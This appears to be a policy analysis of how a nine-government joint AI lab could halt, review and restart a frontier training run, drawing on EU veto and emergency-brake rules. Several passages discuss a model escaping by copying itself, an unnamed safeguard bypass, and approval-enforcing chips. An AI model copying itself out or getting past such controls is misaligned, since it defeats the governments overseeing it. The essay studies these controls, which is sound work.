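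Standing aside still has some advantages. Under a rule like the one for enhanced cooperation, the objector could still attend meetings, see the logs and warn the others. The eight could also promise to pay for any damage, much as the EU protected the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia from the costs of the loan to Ukraine. But those countries faced a financial risk, which money can cover, whereas no payment could retrieve a model that had copied itself to computers around the world.

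The right to go ahead without an objector has the same flaw. The common divorce rules did not affect Swedish courts, but if eight members of the lab complete a training run that the ninth halted for safety, they produce the model the ninth was trying to prevent.

But if the eight could never go ahead, one government could end a run permanently because of a false alarm, or hold it up until it got a concession. The lab might therefore let the eight restart, but only after they had answered the evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse would require the technical teams to present a safety case before training resumed. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. She also thinks researchers can't yet make a complete case for models much more advanced than today's, so pauses will probably be necessary. In the nine-member lab, this requirement could make one member's halt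 last a very long time.

Existing law offers little guidance on how to restart. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained when it could start again.

### A few large decisions

EU governments often avoid outvoting one another because they know they will soon need each other's support. The Council held about 95 public votes a year, according to von Ondarza and Stürzer. A lab that trained one model at a time, for 120 days each, would approve only three runs a year. A member that gave way over one run might wait a long time for a favour in return, and the next decision might matter much less. If the first run produced a model that gave its owners a lasting advantage, the objector could not make up for its defeat by winning the vote on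 the second.

The members' power relative to the project could also change. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) sees some merit in a single global project, because its member states could continue to restrict it. But it warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any one of them. A government that could bargain effectively at the start might have much less influence a few years later.

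Scharpf explains that states show restraint and accept a sacrifice if they trust their partners to do the same for them when needed. While this trust is still developing, an honest disagreement about the purpose of the common project can easily look like betrayal. One side retaliates, and the other responds more harshly. In the lab, the six might suspect that the objector halted the run to help its own AI companies catch up. They might then give its specialist less access to the next run, and the objector would take this as proof that they had something to hide.

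Monthly renewals would help a little, because a 120-day run would need an initial approval and three renewals, so the members would take about twelve decisions a year instead of three. The nine states would probably also deal with each other on defence and trade, so a government could return the favour there. But that would mean linking unrelated subjects, a tactic several EU governments have objected to.

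The danger might bring the members together. Scharpf cites Peter Katzenstein's finding that small European states reach agreement more easily than large ones because they share a sense of vulnerability. If all nine governments believed the model might escape, they would probably not need a special device to stop it. The day 60 case is harder because six of them see only a software fault.

### Who controls the computers?

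An outvoted EU state can seriously weaken a decision by refusing to carry it out, as Hungary and Slovakia did over refugees. The objector in the lab has no such power, because by day 60 it has paid its contribution, the chips are in place and the engineers are working in another country. It can recall its staff, but the lab can probably finish the run without them.

The host government can stop everything without a vote. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company had to disable both models for all customers. According to Perez, the company had no way of separating users by nationality. It restored access in stages. A method of bypassing the safeguards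 had prompted the order, and Anthropic trained a filter to block that method before making the public model available worldwide again on 1 July.

The order concerned models already in use, but a host could give a similar order about a training run. In a joint lab with nine members, the staff of eight would be foreign nationals in the host country, so an order with the same wording could shut them out while the host's own engineers continued the run.

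Conversely, a pause might fail if the host opposed it. The five members in the second version of the case could win the vote on day 60, and training could still continue in the data centre. Perez's study of 1,213 incidents of AI harm suggests that a legal right to stop a system often isn't enough. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents. Where somebody could have stopped an AI agent but didn't, they mostly lacked the technical means rather than the authority. These findings are rough, since two language models classified the incidents and few resemble a dispute among governments.

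Members could station their own people at the data centre to halt training, but the host's police could enter or close the building. A remote switch would not work if, as Hastings-Woodhouse assumes, the data centre is cut off from outside networks for security. Even the US president would then have to send an order to halt through a designated person on site, and so would a foreign government.

The members could also use chips designed to require their approval. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that operate under a set of rules with an expiry date. If the required states don't approve a new set in time, the chips go back to a stricter one, which could prohibit training. In the nine-member lab, this would enforce a 30-day renewal even against the host, if the host's engineers couldn't tamper with the chips.

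The paper suggests that a veto for every approving state might be good, because AI development could then proceed only if all the major parties consented. But it also expects major states to reject any arrangement that could stop their frontier AI research indefinitely. The host of a joint lab would probably be one of those states. It would have to install chips on its own territory that eight other governments could help to switch off, even though it could buy ordinary chips and keep full control.

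## Which parts of the EU devices could a joint AI lab use?

The nine-member lab could combine parts of several EU devices, but it would gain little by copying any one of them whole. Five parts are worth considering: a time-limited suspension, referral to national leaders, a duty to give reasons, a trigger that lets a small group force a discussion, and a written rule for deadlock. The deadlock rule matters most because it determines who wins if talks change nobody's mind.

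### A suspension with a fixed end

A suspension of fixed length would let one member stop the run on its own judgement, while the others would know the longest delay it could cause alone. The EU's brakes on criminal law and social security give the leaders four months, but the foreign policy brake has no time limit.

The European record mainly suggests that an emergency brake makes majority voting easier to accept. Governments gave up unanimity on criminal law in return for one. ELIAMEP, a Greek research institute, argues that if the EU moves to majority voting in foreign policy, smaller states need a "strong and explicit reassurance" that they can always use the existing brakes. A small country might want the same assurance before joining a lab with much larger partners.

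Nobody knows whether the leaders would meet the four-month deadline, since no state is known to have used one of these brakes. A late decision would matter less in the EU, where a draft directive can usually wait another month, than in a lab whose chips would sit idle.

### Referral to national leaders

Referral would move the dispute from the lab's board to presidents and prime ministers. They can offer things a technical delegate cannot, such as money for an independent review, and the host country's leader can order the data centre to comply. Because these leaders cannot judge the logs themselves, the specialists would first have to write down where they agree and disagree.

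Twelve experts appointed by the French and German governments supported this idea, according to Duff's paper on changing the EU treaties. They wanted a "sovereign safety net" in every field that switches to majority voting, so that a state could turn to the European Council when vital national interests were at stake.

But the leaders may already have committed themselves. Öberg notes that the European Council had itself called for common rights for suspects, after criticism of the European arrest warrant, and he thinks this made it hard for a government to use a brake against the resulting laws. Leaders who had publicly launched the lab's training run on day 0 might be just as reluctant to stop it on day 60. EU leaders also have no experience of settling this kind of technical dispute within days.

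### A duty to give reasons

The objecting government would have to put its evidence in writing, attach the logs and state which test result would reassure it, so that the lab's staff could run that test. This report should be due shortly after the stop, because writing it first might delay the stop by hours when an escape attempt by the model was already under way.

In a September 2026 letter, eleven EU governments asked for detailed reasons when a state uses the foreign policy brake. They also asked governments not to hold up a decision by objecting only to specific aspects of it (Pala, 2026, *11 EU countries call for measures to overcome veto obstruction*). The second request would be a bad rule for a lab, where the danger may well lie in one specific aspect, such as a gap in the internet filter.

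Requiring states to give reasons for halting a decision might work better in a joint lab than in the Council, because engineers can often repeat an experiment, while ministers cannot test whether an interest is vital. However, a large training run probably produces many odd logs, and a government with a commercial motive could pick one that looked alarming. The foreign policy brake has not been used, so it provides no evidence of how often this would happen.

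### A trigger that forces discussion

Under the Ioannina formula, any three of the nine members could require the board to discuss their concerns and look for a solution. This would suit members that wanted more safety tests but did not think the evidence justified a halt.

There is little European evidence on how well the Ioannina mechanism works. Its one confirmed use was over farm aid in 1995, when the majority was still waiting for its law during the talks. That case does not show what concessions opponents could win if the majority's project continued while they negotiated.

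The lab would have to write the trigger as a share of its members. If it grew from nine members to fifteen, three members would be a fifth of the lab instead of a third, and five votes would no longer be a majority. The EU has a similar problem. *11 EU members push to curb foreign policy vetoes* (Nuttall, 2026) reports an analysis by the Danish think tank EUROPA, which found that governments changed the voting rules before earlier enlargements but have not agreed on such a reform for the next one. The think tank expects Ukraine's entry to make new blocking minorities possible.

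### Does the proposal die, or do the willing proceed?

Under European Union law, a draft social security law fails if the leaders remain deadlocked. If they remain deadlocked over a draft criminal law, nine or more states may adopt it without the state that objected.

If the lab copied the social security rule and the leaders could not agree about the run stopped on day 60, the run would end. By then it would have used about €330 million worth of chip time, at the rate estimated earlier for a lab with 100,000 chips. Much of this might not be wasted, since the leaders could ask for a new plan that started from the last checkpoint, perhaps without internet access. The six supporters would have enough votes to approve it, but the objector could stop the new run too, so one government would have a veto over all training in the lab. The veto would protect everyone if the objector was right about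 the danger, but they would lose the model if the objector was wrong.

Under the criminal law rule, any three members could continue, so the six could proceed without the objector. The objector would have gained time to warn others and prepare its defences, but the six would be using a checkpoint and computers that it had helped pay for. This problem did not arise when 14 states adopted common divorce rules without Sweden, because they took nothing from Sweden. The lab's founding treaty would have to say who keeps the chips and the weights after a split, and whether the objector gets its money back.

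The EU has much more experience of willing states going ahead without the others than of an emergency brake stopping a draft law for good. Bottner (2022) asks whether going ahead in this way, known as enhanced cooperation, strengthens integration or endangers cohesion and solidarity among the members. No case so far has followed an emergency brake, so nobody knows how a government would behave if it pulled the brake and the others went ahead without it.

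Öberg suggests that a state is most likely to use the criminal law brake when it knows the other states can go ahead without it. If he is right, this rule would make governments in the lab more willing to raise an alarm, because they would not be blamed for stopping the whole project, but it would also make the alarm less effective.

The choice looks different for a release, and it depends on the form the release takes.

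| Decision | If the proposal dies | If the willing proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a training run | The run ends and the objector has a veto | The others finish the model after a delay |
| Offer a model through the lab's servers | The model stays inside the lab, which can propose the release again | Users in the willing countries get it, and the lab can withdraw it later |
| Publish the weights | The weights stay secret | Anyone can copy them, including people in the objector's country |

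If the objector was worried about something within its own borders, such as privacy law or the effect on schools, the willing members could reasonably release the model through the lab's servers, because the lab could refuse to serve users in the objector's country. That would not help if the objector feared that criminals elsewhere would use the model to attack its hospitals. For publishing the weights, only the social security rule makes sense, because the willing members cannot confine the consequences to their own countries.

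A release that fails a vote is also fairly easy to revive. When the 2019 social security deal failed in the Council, Agence Europe reported that a majority had been within reach, and one source thought Poland alone, or the Czech Republic and Sweden together, could have changed the result. The presidency said talks would continue, and the existing rules applied in the meantime. A lab could likewise keep offering its older models while its members argued about a new one.

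If a safety alarm stopped a training run, a joint lab could keep it stopped until a majority voted to resume it. This rule would fall between the two EU approaches, neither of which works well for a training run. One gives a single government a veto, and the other would let a third of the members override the alarm.

### The nine-member lab under a combined rule

Suppose the lab adopts a rule that lets any member immediately stop a run for 14 days. The leaders then meet, and the run resumes only if five members vote for it.

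On day 60 the objector orders the stop. Staff save a checkpoint and use it only for tests. The objector hands over its written reasons, and specialists from all nine countries spend two weeks trying to reproduce what the logs seemed to show. On day 74 the leaders vote. If the six supporters still think the cause was a software fault, the run resumes that day and finishes on day 134 instead of day 120. The 14-day stop costs up to €77 million in idle chips, or less if the lab uses them for other work.

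The objector also needs only two of the six supporters to abstain to keep the run stopped, because resumption would then get four votes and it needs five. This may help the objector more than the 14 days do. As with an approval that expires every 30 days, the supporters have to find the five votes, so unsure members help the side that wants to wait.

The rule also has to limit repeated stops. Without a limit, the objector could order another stop on day 74 and every two weeks after that, and the run would never get past the point it had reached on day 60. If each member had one stop per run, the three worried members could take turns and delay the finish by 42 days. Once the leaders have voted to resume, it might be better to require three members to order another stop together. If the objector then found worse evidence on day 90, it would need two partners, most obviously the two members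 that had shared its worries.

None of this works if the host keeps the machines running, so the rule still depends on some physical means of enforcing the stop.

### Changing the length and the vote

A false alarm does more harm when the stop is longer. In the table, we assume that the six supporters do not change their minds and that five votes are enough to resume.

| Length of the stop | Leaders vote | Run finishes | Cost of idle chips, at most |
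|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Day 63 | Day 123 | €16 million |
| 14 days | Day 74 | Day 134 | €77 million |
| 30 days | Day 90 | Day 150 | €164 million |
| Four months | About day 180 | About day 240 | €667 million |

A three-day stop seems to cause little delay, but it may not give engineers enough time. OpenAI took 11 days to resume training after its incident in September 2026, and it didn't need agreement from other governments. If the leaders had to vote on day 63 without clear test results, the less certain supporters might abstain, and the stop could last longer than three days. Fourteen days seems a sensible starting point, though the evidence for it comes from one company's pauses.

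The vote needed to resume has a greater effect on who controls the run:

| Votes needed to resume | Result with six in favour | Members needed to keep the run stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Three | It resumes | Seven |
| Five | It resumes | Five |
| Seven | It stays stopped | Three |
| Nine | It stays stopped | One |

With a threshold of three, the objector can count on little more than the length of the stop, because holding the run any longer would require winning over four of the six supporters. With a threshold of nine, the length hardly matters, since the objector alone can keep the run from resuming for as long as it likes. The eleven EU governments warned that a culture of consensus that prevents common action leaves "legitimacy but no strength", as Liboreiro reports. A lab with a threshold of nine would face that risk every time somebody raised an alarm. A threshold of seven would let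 the three worried members hold the run together, but no single government could do so alone. That might suit a lab whose members feared an accident more than delay.

### Would members use the brake to bargain?

A brake that costs nothing to use may tempt governments to use it for other purposes, with a worrying log as the pretext.

Hungary's veto of the budget change for the Ukraine loan is good evidence for this concern. The veto ended soon after Viktor Orbán's election defeat, but the Polish research institute OSW (2026) says the direct reason was the return of Russian oil deliveries. If so, Hungary held out until it got what it demanded.

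IEP@BU's *Veto Power Does Not Protect the National Interest* argues that vetoes encourage governments to treat each decision in isolation and block those they fear losing. It cites Italy, the only state that had not ratified a revised treaty on the euro area's rescue fund. This problem could be worse in a lab that makes only a few large decisions.

No government is known to have used one of the Lisbon Treaty's emergency brakes to extract a concession, which is evidence that members of a joint lab might not do so either. But these brakes cover only a few fields, and governments that opposed a measure could often join a blocking minority instead. A lab member that objects to a training run has no such alternative once the run has begun, so it would have more reason to use the brake.

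How much a government could extract depends mostly on the vote needed to resume. Hungary could hold up the loan for as long as it wanted, and Ukraine urgently needed the money. Under the combined rule, six determined supporters can restart the run on day 74, so they have little reason to offer a concession worth more than two weeks of delay. If resuming required all nine votes, the objector could demand something close to the value of the whole run. The bargaining objection is therefore very strong if resuming takes nine votes and much weaker if it takes five. Even with five, a member could time its objection for when a two-week delay would matter more than usual, for example when a rival lab was about to finish a similar model.

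The lab could charge a member for the idle chips if the others voted to resume. That would discourage false alarms but also honest warnings, especially from small countries, for which €77 million is a serious expense. EU governments already seem reluctant to pull a brake alone, so a charge would probably do more harm than good. The lab could instead charge a member only if it had concealed or invented evidence.
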